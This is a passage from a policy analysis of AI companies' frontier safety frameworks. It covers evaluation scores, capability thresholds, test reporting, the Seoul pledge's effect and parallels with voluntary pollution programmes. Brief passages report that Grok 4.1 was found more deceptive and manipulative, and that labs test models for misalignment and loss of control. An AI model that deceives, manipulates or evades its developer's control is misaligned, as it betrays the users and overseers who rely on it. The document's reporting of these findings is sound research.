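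A better objection to the scores is that a company can earn marks for firm promises whether or not it keeps them. SaferAI acknowledges this, citing xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind loses marks for hedging, although a hedge may be an honest account of what a company expects to do. SaferAI still has a good reason to penalise hedges. A company publishes a framework so that others can predict what it will do and notice if it does something else, and they can't do either when the framework only lists what the company "may" do.

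SaferAI also reports that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests after its release in July 2025. xAI dropped these thresholds from the final framework, published in August, but kept some other numerical limits. If SaferAI is right, xAI removed a threshold about a month after releasing a model that had crossed it, which publishing thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

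### Where late adopters wrote the better text

On some criteria, late adopters matched or beat all three labs. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on measures to protect model weights and scored 74 per cent for them, against 40 per cent each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, where OpenAI scored zero, and for naming the executives responsible for risks. NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, partly because it promises regular safety drills. Naver tied with OpenAI for the highest score on board oversight.

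Most of these strengths come from expertise the companies already had. Amazon runs a cloud business that depends on security, and Microsoft has had internal auditors for decades. They adopted the idea of a safety framework and applied this expertise to it. Their additions are useful, since another lab could copy Amazon's security section, but they don't show that the late adopters learned to test for dangerous capabilities.

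The safety-adjacent labs are generally ahead on testing. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for explaining how it would elicit a model's full abilities, and Anthropic scored 75. Microsoft matched Anthropic, but five of the twelve companies scored zero. On the wider set of criteria for monitoring capabilities, Anthropic scored 64 per cent and Cohere scored zero.

### Three biological thresholds, part by part

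A threshold for biological weapons has to specify who gets the model's help, how much help counts, what that person can then do, and what baseline that help is measured against. The table breaks down one threshold from G42 and two from the safety-adjacent labs, using the texts METR collected.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Someone with only introductory biology experience |
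| How much | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to succeed | "Uplift" | "Enabling" |
| To do what | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | Develop a biological weapon |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | Not stated |

OpenAI's threshold is the most specific. A tester could check it by recruiting people with some technical training, giving half of them the model and the other half search engines and textbooks from 2021, and setting both groups a harmless task that resembles making a known agent. The tester would still have to decide how many must succeed before the help counts as "meaningful".

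With G42's wording, the tester would also have to choose the comparison and decide how dangerous an agent must be to count as a weapon. Google DeepMind has closer ties to the safety field, but its threshold is no clearer and is even harder for an outsider to apply. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so the tester would need the company's reference scenarios and an estimate of both numbers.

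OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one clear advantage in that they compare their models with a world without today's chatbots, so a rival's release cannot make those models look harmless. Amazon and Microsoft compare a model with whatever tools already exist, as Meta did until April 2026.

But competitors can still affect what the labs do once a model has crossed a threshold. According to SaferAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses about "marginal risk". Under Anthropic's, for example, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer has a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's model would still be above the threshold, but the company's response would be weaker.

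### Who has reported tests

The next table shows which late adopters have reported dangerous-capability tests since publishing their frameworks. Tests for bias or ordinary toxicity do not count.

| Company | Models with reported tests | Risks tested | Result compared with a threshold or risk level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier, Nova 2.0 Lite | CBRN weapons, cyber, AI research | Yes |
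| Meta | Muse Spark and two later versions | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber, loss of control | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Biology, chemistry, cyber, deception | No |
| Microsoft | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Cyber | No |
| G42 | None known; runs a leaderboard of model risks | | |
| NVIDIA | None known | | |
| Naver | None known | | |
| Cohere | None known | | |
| Magic | None known | | |

As far as is known, two late adopters have reported tests in full, two in part and five not at all. Some of the five may have reasons for reporting none. NVIDIA said it had no frontier models under development, and Magic may never have reached the coding score that would require it to test. G42 has reported no tests, though it scored highest among the late adopters in SaferAI's study.

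Apart from G42, the scores fit the test record fairly well. The four late adopters that reported testing (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) all scored at least 16 per cent, and the three that scored 11 or less reported none. A detailed framework may make testing more likely, but the simpler explanation is that these four are large developers with the money to write detailed frameworks and run tests.

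The xAI entry comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which examined what nine companies reported about their main models. xAI published Grok 4.1's scores on biology, chemistry and hacking questions, some of them from a version without safeguards. xAI found the model more deceptive and manipulative than Grok 4 but did not assign a risk level. It published nothing on AI research, and one of the index's reviewers saw "gaping holes" in the assessment.

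### What the labs' tests add

The three labs reported more. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared the model's answers about laboratory procedures with those of twelve PhD experts and tested it on fifteen simulated network attacks. Safety training can hide a model's abilities, which was a weakness of Amazon's first tests, so OpenAI also gave outside researchers a version that refuses less. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to try to get help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7.

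Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each level at which stronger safeguards would be due, which gives the company a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but in further tests it fell short of the level that would require stronger safeguards. Meta's framework has a similar warning threshold for hacking.

Meta's testing covers nearly the same risks as that of the safety-adjacent labs. The index records tests of Muse Spark for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). OpenAI covered the same four areas for GPT-5.5. Neither company reported assessing manipulation as a separate risk, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did.

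A late adopter has recently done more on uplift studies than the safety-adjacent labs. The Future of Life Institute found that no company in its index had reported a controlled trial with human participants for the main model the institute examined. Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had mentioned none since its report on GPT-5. For Google DeepMind, the index lists a laboratory trial, coordinated and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

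Amazon, which the index does not cover, ran its large uplift study on Nova 2.0 Lite and reported the result in little detail. The labs skipped this kind of study for their newest models, which are much more capable than Nova 2.0 Lite and more likely to be dangerous.

Neither group has made its safety evaluations fully independent. The index's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. METR's reviews of Amazon's work compare well with this, though METR relied mostly on material Amazon supplied.

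### Three rounds of grades

The index appears about every six months, so it can show whether the gap is closing. The earlier grades in the table come from two Future of Life Institute reports, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and, for December, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). "Risk assessment" covers testing that companies have carried out, and "framework" covers the published text.

| Company | Risk assessment, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
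|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D+ | D+ | D |

Meta has moved closer to the three safety-adjacent labs. Its framework is now graded one step below Google DeepMind's, but its risk assessment is still a full letter grade behind those of all three labs. The reviewers' evidence does not include Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1. xAI has fallen back on both measures since December.

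A one-step change in a grade may be noise, because the reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, not every reviewer grades every area, and a new member joined the panel for the latest edition. Risk assessment grades for Anthropic and OpenAI rose and then fell within a year.

The index also covers only two of the late adopters, Meta and xAI. It omits the companies least likely to have tested, such as Naver and Cohere, so the average late adopter is probably further behind than these grades suggest.

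Among the lowest-graded companies, publishing a framework makes surprisingly little difference to the grade. xAI got a D for its framework, while Zhipu and Alibaba, which have not published one, got a D-. The reviewers gave those two some credit for having safety teams. Zhipu's overall score is higher than xAI's (0.88 versus 0.65, on a scale where an A is worth 4). However, the overall score also includes current harms, a category xAI failed because of abusive images made with Grok.

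The index's framework grades use SaferAI's indicators and draw on the evidence SaferAI collected, but the Future of Life Institute's own panel assigned the grades. The index and SaferAI's study both place Anthropic first, as does the Midas Project. Because the panel started from much of the same material as SaferAI, its decision to put Google DeepMind above Meta shows how much these rankings depend on the graders' judgement.

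### The labs loosen their own texts

The gap could also narrow without the late adopters improving, because the labs' frameworks have begun to weaken. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026 and lists four later ones. SaferAI scored version 2.2, which still had the commitment.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute describe Anthropic's new position as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. One judged that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Under its revised framework, OpenAI can also adjust its requirements in response to competitors. A reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

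The labs have a reasonable argument for pausing only if their rivals do too. If one company stops and the others carry on, someone still builds the dangerous model, perhaps a developer that takes less care. A company might also break a promise to pause alone when under pressure, in which case a conditional promise is at least more honest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that other well-funded developers in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

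But if every company waits for the others, none of them stops. According to the index, these proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A threshold is useful because a company fixes its response before it knows how much money is at stake. An exception based on what competitors do lets the company reconsider that response when it has the most reason to continue.

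The change would probably affect Anthropic's results differently on each of the three measures. METR might still credit Anthropic with a condition for halting development, because even a weak condition can count. SaferAI would presumably lower its score, since it penalises discretionary wording. The index's panel raised the grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticised the retreat, apparently because the rest of the text was more detailed than anyone else's.

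The retreat also changes the example the labs set for late adopters. A company that used Anthropic's policy as a model in early 2025 would have found a commitment to pause unilaterally. The labs' current policies contain exceptions that depend on what competitors do, so a company starting from them can cite the most safety-minded companies in the industry to justify including one.

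## How much of this the Seoul pledge caused

Nine companies published a first safety framework after the Seoul summit, but some might have done so without the pledge. The British government had been asking for similar documents since 2023, the largest developers had formed an industry body for frontier risks, and the EU and California were working on laws. The pledge caused only the frameworks that these pressures would not have produced by the same date.

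The pledge's effect depends on which late adopters would have published capability thresholds by February 2025 if the summit had gone ahead without a company pledge and nothing else had changed. METR would still have offered advice, the three safety-adjacent labs would still have had their frameworks, and governments would still have met in Paris.

The pledge could explain the thresholds of at most five companies: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Magic published its thresholds before it joined, and Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA never published any. If documents without thresholds count too, the maximum is eight. A framework counts even if a law would have forced the company to write one in 2026, because the pledge would still have brought it forward.

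| Date | Pressure | What it asked of companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Test models before release; no thresholds |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Work with other members on safety research and good practice |
| October 2023 | British request before the Bletchley summit | Describe safety policies in nine areas |
| February to September 2024 | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | Write safety protocols and hire an auditor |
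| March 2024 | EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | Evaluate and reduce severe risks, from August 2025 |
| From November 2024 | Drafts of the EU Code of Practice | Write a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office |
| January 2025 | California's SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it |

The White House commitments are the weakest of these rival explanations. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft signed them in July 2023, but more than a year later none had published a framework.

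### When Britain asked without a deadline

The October 2023 request is the best available comparison because the same government asked some of the same companies for much the same thing. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists responsible capability scaling as the first of the nine areas and describes it as "a framework for managing risk as companies scale the capability of frontier AI systems". Electronic Specifier's *Leading AI companies publish safety policies* explains that a company doing this would state in advance which risks it will monitor.

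Six companies had answered by 27 October, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). The UK Parliament website also names a seventh, Inflection. Of the seven, only Anthropic had a framework at the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within seven months, before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft did not. Amazon's answer, as described earlier, named no conditions under which it would hold a model back. In September 2024, almost a year after the request, Alaga and colleagues still counted only four frameworks anywhere, from the three labs and Magic. (They did not count Naver's.)

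Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frontier safety frameworks in February 2025. The British government had asked for these, as it had asked for the safety policies that companies published in 2023. Companies could meet the 2023 request by describing whatever they already did, but at Seoul they agreed to define risk thresholds and publish by a set date.

Other changes confound the comparison. By 2025 models were more capable, and a company that wanted to write a framework had several to copy. Amazon may have needed sixteen months and would have finished in February 2025 even without a pledge, but it is unlikely that Meta and Microsoft also happened to need the same sixteen months.

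### The industry body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by the time OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, shortly before the Paris summit, but OpenAI does not say when. The date matters because a company that joined the Forum and signed the pledge in the same few weeks may have done both for the same reason.

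Forum members were more likely to publish a framework. Of the sixteen companies that had no framework when they joined the pledge, three were in the Forum by February 2025 (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft), and all three published one. Only five of the other thirteen did. The Forum probably caused some of that difference, since members could learn from companies that had already written a framework, and Amazon borrowed the Forum's definitions. But the three members are also among the richest companies in the world and could have paid for a framework without help.

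Microsoft's record weakens the case for crediting the Forum, because Microsoft was a founder yet went about a year and a half without publishing a framework. The Forum seems to have helped companies keep their promise, but it doesn't seem that it would have led them to publish by February 2025 on its own. It also cannot directly explain the frameworks from Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, which were not members.

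### Laws that had not arrived

SB 1047 could have been a powerful cause, because any developer that expected it to become law had good reason to start drafting safety protocols in the summer of 2024. The bill would have required a full set of protocols before a developer trained a very large model, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. It would also have required an outside auditor and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have had to pay up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

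But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. If the bill had been the main reason companies published safety frameworks, they should have published before the veto or lost interest after it. Instead, six companies published a framework or a draft five months later. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had introduced its successor on 7 January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, but nobody could know then whether it would pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and international rules, recounts how the new Trump administration was turning AI policy towards deregulation from the start. Fear of American law therefore seems an unlikely reason for an American company to have published a safety framework in February 2025.

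The EU is a better candidate, since its law had already passed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In February 2025, the first duties were therefore six months away and enforcement was eighteen months away. Large companies prepare that early, and drafts of the Code were circulating while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were presumably writing their safety frameworks.

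The EU Code gives companies a reason to write a framework but little reason to publish it. A company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it, but need only publish a summary, and only if doing so is necessary to reduce risk. A company preparing for the Code could have kept its framework internal until August.

Meta and Mistral fit this reading. Meta published a framework and later refused to sign the Code, while Mistral signed the Code but has not published a framework. If European law had been the main reason for publishing, one would expect the opposite. But these are only two companies, and Meta is the weaker example. The AI Act binds it whether or not it signs the Code, and it refused months after publishing, so it may have written its framework with European law in mind. Mistral is stronger evidence because, as a European company, it had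 every reason to write a framework and still did not publish one. It had also signed the Seoul pledge, however, and that did not lead it to publish one either.

### The February rush

Seven signatories other than Magic published between June 2024 and February 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Naver published in June and the other six in February, the month of the deadline. If each company had picked one of the nine months at random, the chance of six or more picking February would have been about 1 in 84,000, so the deadline clearly affected when they published.

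The Paris summit was held the same month, however, and companies like to have something to announce at a summit, so perhaps they would have brought frameworks there without having promised any. The other summits suggest that they would not have. The host of the Bletchley summit made a direct request to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft beforehand, but they published no thresholds. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 set no deadline for frameworks, and no signatory seems to have published its first framework for that summit. The New Delhi comparison is weak, because by 2026 the willing companies had already published.

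Amazon, Microsoft and G42 also mentioned the pledge when they presented their frameworks. Naver did not mention it in its press release, which fits the suspicion that the company was working on a framework before the pledge.

A company can cite the pledge in a framework it would have published anyway, though, so a citation alone does not show that the pledge caused the publication. OpenAI's update before the Paris summit, for example, reports progress on the Seoul commitments but describes a framework from December 2023, five months before the pledge. OpenAI was also working on a revised version, which it planned to publish "later this year", so the deadline did not speed up the revision either. The citations from Amazon, Microsoft and G42 are stronger evidence because those companies had no framework to cite before Seoul.

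### Would the signers have published anyway?

At first sight, comparing signatories with companies that stayed out suggests that the pledge had a large effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve developers with a framework, all of them signatories. The twelve do not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign, or the four Korean companies that signed only the looser business pledge.

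Most of this evidence is weak. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the pledge and published no framework, but the three Chinese companies that signed published none either. Signing made no visible difference within China, so DeepSeek's lack of a framework reflects conditions there and shows very little about the pledge's effect. The Korean comparison is slightly better, but it rests on Naver, whose framework has no thresholds, and the pledge may have had little influence on it.

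Selection is also a problem, because a company that already plans to publish a framework loses nothing by promising one and is therefore more likely to sign. If all the signers were like that, the pledge would have recorded their plans without changing them. Magic is a clear example, since it published its framework before signing. NVIDIA may be another. It joined three days before the Paris summit and published by March, so its document was probably well advanced when it signed. CSIS also thinks it likely that the pledge's wording came out of negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the Seoul summit, in which case the companies may have agreed mainly to things they were already prepared to do.

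Selection can't be the full explanation, because eight of the sixteen companies that joined without a framework were willing to sign but never published one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also behaved differently in 2025 than they had after the 2023 request. Selection can explain that difference only if all three changed their minds about frameworks between October 2023 and May 2024 and signed because of it. That is possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had shown in the meantime that a company could publish a framework and keep releasing models.

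### Between three frameworks and eight

A cautious lower bound counts only companies that had no framework before Seoul, published one in the deadline month, and named the pledge as a source. Amazon, G42 and Microsoft meet these conditions, and all three set thresholds. The upper bound remains eight frameworks, five of them with thresholds.

The pledge's true effect is probably somewhere in between. The odds in the table are rough judgements about each company, and someone else could reasonably put any of them twenty percentage points higher or lower.

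| Company | Thresholds | Reason to credit the pledge | Reason for doubt | Chance it owes its framework to the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Set no conditions in 2023; cites Seoul | In the Forum; owns part of Anthropic | 80% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Traces its framework to Seoul | Forum founder; close to OpenAI | 80% |
| G42 | Yes | Cites Seoul; published four days before Paris | May have wanted to reassure American suppliers | 80% |
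| Cohere | No | Published during the Paris summit, though it doubts the risks | Business customers may like to see a policy | 80% |
| Meta | Yes | Published a week before Paris, after nothing in 2023 | In the Forum; wanted to defend open release | 60% |
| xAI | Yes | Posted its draft in the deadline month | Its owner and its safety adviser already worried about extreme risks | 50% |
| NVIDIA | No | Published within weeks of joining | Adapted a procedure it already had | 50% |
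| Naver | No | Published 27 days after signing | Probably had much of the material already | 30% |

Adding up the odds gives about five frameworks, three or four of them with thresholds.

Cohere is near the top because it is hard to see why a company so doubtful about severe risks would publish a "frontier" framework during the Paris summit unless it had promised to. The pledge seems to have had its clearest effect on Cohere's decision to publish, but to have barely changed the company's views.

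A sceptic could still argue that the Seoul pledge caused none of the spread in testing. Ritchie and colleagues describe Seoul as one step in a British effort that had begun before Bletchley. If the pledge had failed in May 2024, British officials might have tried again a few months later at the Paris summit. This is a fair point about the text signed in Seoul, but a poor argument against pledges in general, because the replacement would also have been a pledge.

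### Tests and revisions after the law caught up

These odds don't apply to what companies did in 2026, when the largest developers had to publish a framework. The table compares the pledge with the two main sets of rules that followed it.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions |
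| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, using measurable tiers and safety margins | The company |
| Test results | No clear duty to publish | Report to the AI Office before release | Public summary by the day of release |
| Outside evaluators | As appropriate | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used them |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | No rule |
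| Penalty | None | Enforcement under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models above that threshold in estimates by the research group Epoch AI, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is almost certainly higher, since many developers do not disclose how much computing they use. But the law misses some late adopters' models, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which used less than a tenth of the threshold amount in pre-training.

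The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. Other American states are following California. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same size criteria as California's SB 53. Illinois has approved SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation. Legislators in New York and California removed that requirement from their bills. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills at earlier stages.

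Amazon's first test report is the one the law explains least. Amazon published it in July 2025, before the EU duties began. Nova Premier was already on the market, so Amazon had until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance. SB 53 had not yet passed. If the pledge led Amazon to write its framework, it probably also helped bring about the report, though Amazon was red-teaming its models long before the pledge.

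Meta's revision of April 2026 looks different because three of its changes closely match California's SB 53. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Meta extended its coverage to every model trained with at least 10^26 operations, essentially the same threshold as in SB 53. It also promised a public report with each frontier release, which the law requires. Meta may have had other reasons for each change, but the law is the simplest explanation for all of them together.

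The law also sets a stricter deadline than Meta's own promise. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new model. Meta published its full report on Muse Spark twenty days after the launch. If SB 53 covers the model, Meta had to publish at least a summary by launch day, and it is unclear whether it did.

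Legislation almost certainly shaped Microsoft's revision, because its 2026 framework uses the EU, California and New York laws to decide which models to screen. xAI published the final version of its framework eighteen days after the EU duties began, which suggests that the duties influenced it but doesn't prove it. Naver's second framework follows Korean law.

The pledge had most of its direct effect between May 2024 and the summer of 2025. After that, the law explains anything a large developer published at least as well as the pledge does.

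SB 53 does not guarantee good frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company must follow its framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after the law took effect, and SB 53 did not prohibit this.

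The fines could even make the documents worse by encouraging companies to write vaguer promises. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break, and so to be fined for, than a promise to halt development above a certain test score. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, and lawyers usually respond to such uncertainty by cutting specific commitments.

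Anthropic argued the opposite when it supported the bill, saying that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Both effects could be real, since the law makes it harder for a company to stop publishing altogether but also discourages it from publishing anything precise.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The law is better than the Seoul pledge, under which nobody could impose a penalty, but it relies on the same journalists and watchdogs to notice violations.

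### Did Seoul serve as a model for the laws?

Some people would say this counting misses the pledge's most important role, as a first draft of the laws. CSIS compared nine texts, including the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and six state bills, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks and reduce them.

Supporters of SB 53 also presented it as turning voluntary promises into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols, and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Brookings likewise calls the law an attempt to convert years of corporate commitments into public accountability in *What is California's AI safety law*.

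But neither passage names Seoul, and the "voluntary commitments" could just as well be the White House ones. In its findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature credits "the major artificial intelligence developers" with making frameworks an industry best practice and does not mention the summit. The Assembly committee lists three inspirations for the bill: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a report by experts Newsom convened after his veto.

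The dates also count against crediting the pledge. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and the EU passed its AI Act in March. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The laws also cannot have taken everything from Seoul, since most of the texts protect whistleblowers, whom the pledge does not mention. Many also require companies to report serious incidents. SB 53 leaves out the pledge's most demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain. The EU Code keeps a version of that promise, but Anthropic's policy had one before either the pledge or the Code.

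CSIS has a more convincing account, which it calls coevolution. The rules resemble one another because many of the same people and companies worked on all of them between late 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the expert report behind SB 53. On this view, the Seoul commitments and the laws came out of the same discussions, and the laws would look much the same without the commitments.

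A weaker version of the claim holds up. CSIS also finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. The pledge helped to create that practice. In May 2024 a legislator could point to frameworks from only three companies, all unusually worried about AI. By the time the legislature passed SB 53, twelve companies had them, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A bill requiring what the industry's largest companies already do is much easier to defend than one based on Anthropic's practices.

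The debate over SB 53 gives this some support. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Wiener's office named Meta. Without late adopters, both lists would have included only the three safety-adjacent labs.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. But in the passages the committee quotes, they complained about which developers it covered, trade secrets, whistleblowers and the size of the fines, and did not object to publishing a framework in itself. They may have accepted the idea because their members were already doing it. They may also have been relieved that the bill was no longer SB 1047, and so objected only to the details.

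## What voluntary pledges in other industries lead one to expect

The best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary pledges comes from American pollution programmes of the 1990s. The law already required most larger plants to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers could compare companies that had pledged with companies that had not. Most members of these programmes did the paperwork, fewer clearly changed their behaviour, and it was often doubtful whether the pledge had caused the change.

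### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution, process safety and dealing with neighbours.

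The codes specified what companies had to organise but let them decide how much pollution to cut. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but had never done so.

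King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Members did not cut their releases faster than non-members. In some models, members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

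The comparison with non-members is essential because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over those years. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the programme.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike and shelters the worst of them. The Seoul commitments did this only until the deadline for publishing frameworks. Anyone could then see that Microsoft had written down levels of dangerous capability and that IBM had described its existing governance.

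### What auditors added

The chemical association responded to doubts about Responsible Care by making independent certification mandatory from 2005, with members' first audits due by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

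One likely reason is that companies could pass the audits without reaching any particular level of emissions. According to an early draft of the 2019 paper (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), a company earned its certificate by having a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The yearly audits that G42 promised could have the same problem.

Another possible reason is that the law had come to require most of Responsible Care's activities. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. A plant that already had to do most of these things had less to change in response to an audit. The Seoul commitments are now in a similar position, at least for developers large enough to fall under SB 53.

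Audits may sometimes work. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard. Vidovic and colleagues call two studies of that standard the most systematic, and both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. Nobody seems to know why similar audits had different results.

### 33/50

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991 and gave it two numerical goals. It wanted national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals to fall by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency wrote to some 8,100 companies, and about 1,300 of them, or one in six, made a clear commitment. They accounted for more than 60 per cent of the 1988 emissions, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot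 or Stick Effective?*

Companies did not have to promise a particular reduction and faced no penalty for dropping out. In return for joining, they got a certificate, some good publicity and a chance to learn from other companies. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the programme had a public measure of results in the Toxics Release Inventory, to which companies had to report whether or not they joined.

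The country reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early, but it is hard to tell how much of the reduction the programme caused. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 40 per cent of the reductions up to that point had happened before the programme existed, and that companies outside it had made 26 per cent. Depending on how far these two shares overlap, reductions made by participants while the programme was running were between 34 and 60 per cent of the total, and some of those would have happened anyway.

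The Seoul count needs the same correction, since four of the twelve frameworks are older than their company's signature.

Economists have disagreed about 33/50 ever since:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms from 1991 to 1993. They found that joining led to a significant fall in toxic releases, even after they corrected for the kind of firm that chose to join.
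- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at manufacturers in 19 industry groups up to 1995. They concluded that releases fell because of an independent trend. (This is Neha Khanna, who did not work on the 1999 study.)
- In their 2011 paper, Vidovic and Khanna compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Plants that had also made their own commitment did not cut releases more than plants that had not.
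- *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) again found faster reductions among participants, though the effect was weaker with company-level data on who took part.

The 2011 design controls well for differences between companies, but it could miss a real effect. If a head office joined and then told every plant to cut its releases, plants with and without their own commitment would have improved together. So 33/50 may have had a modest effect, but there seems to be no good evidence that Responsible Care reduced its members' releases at all.

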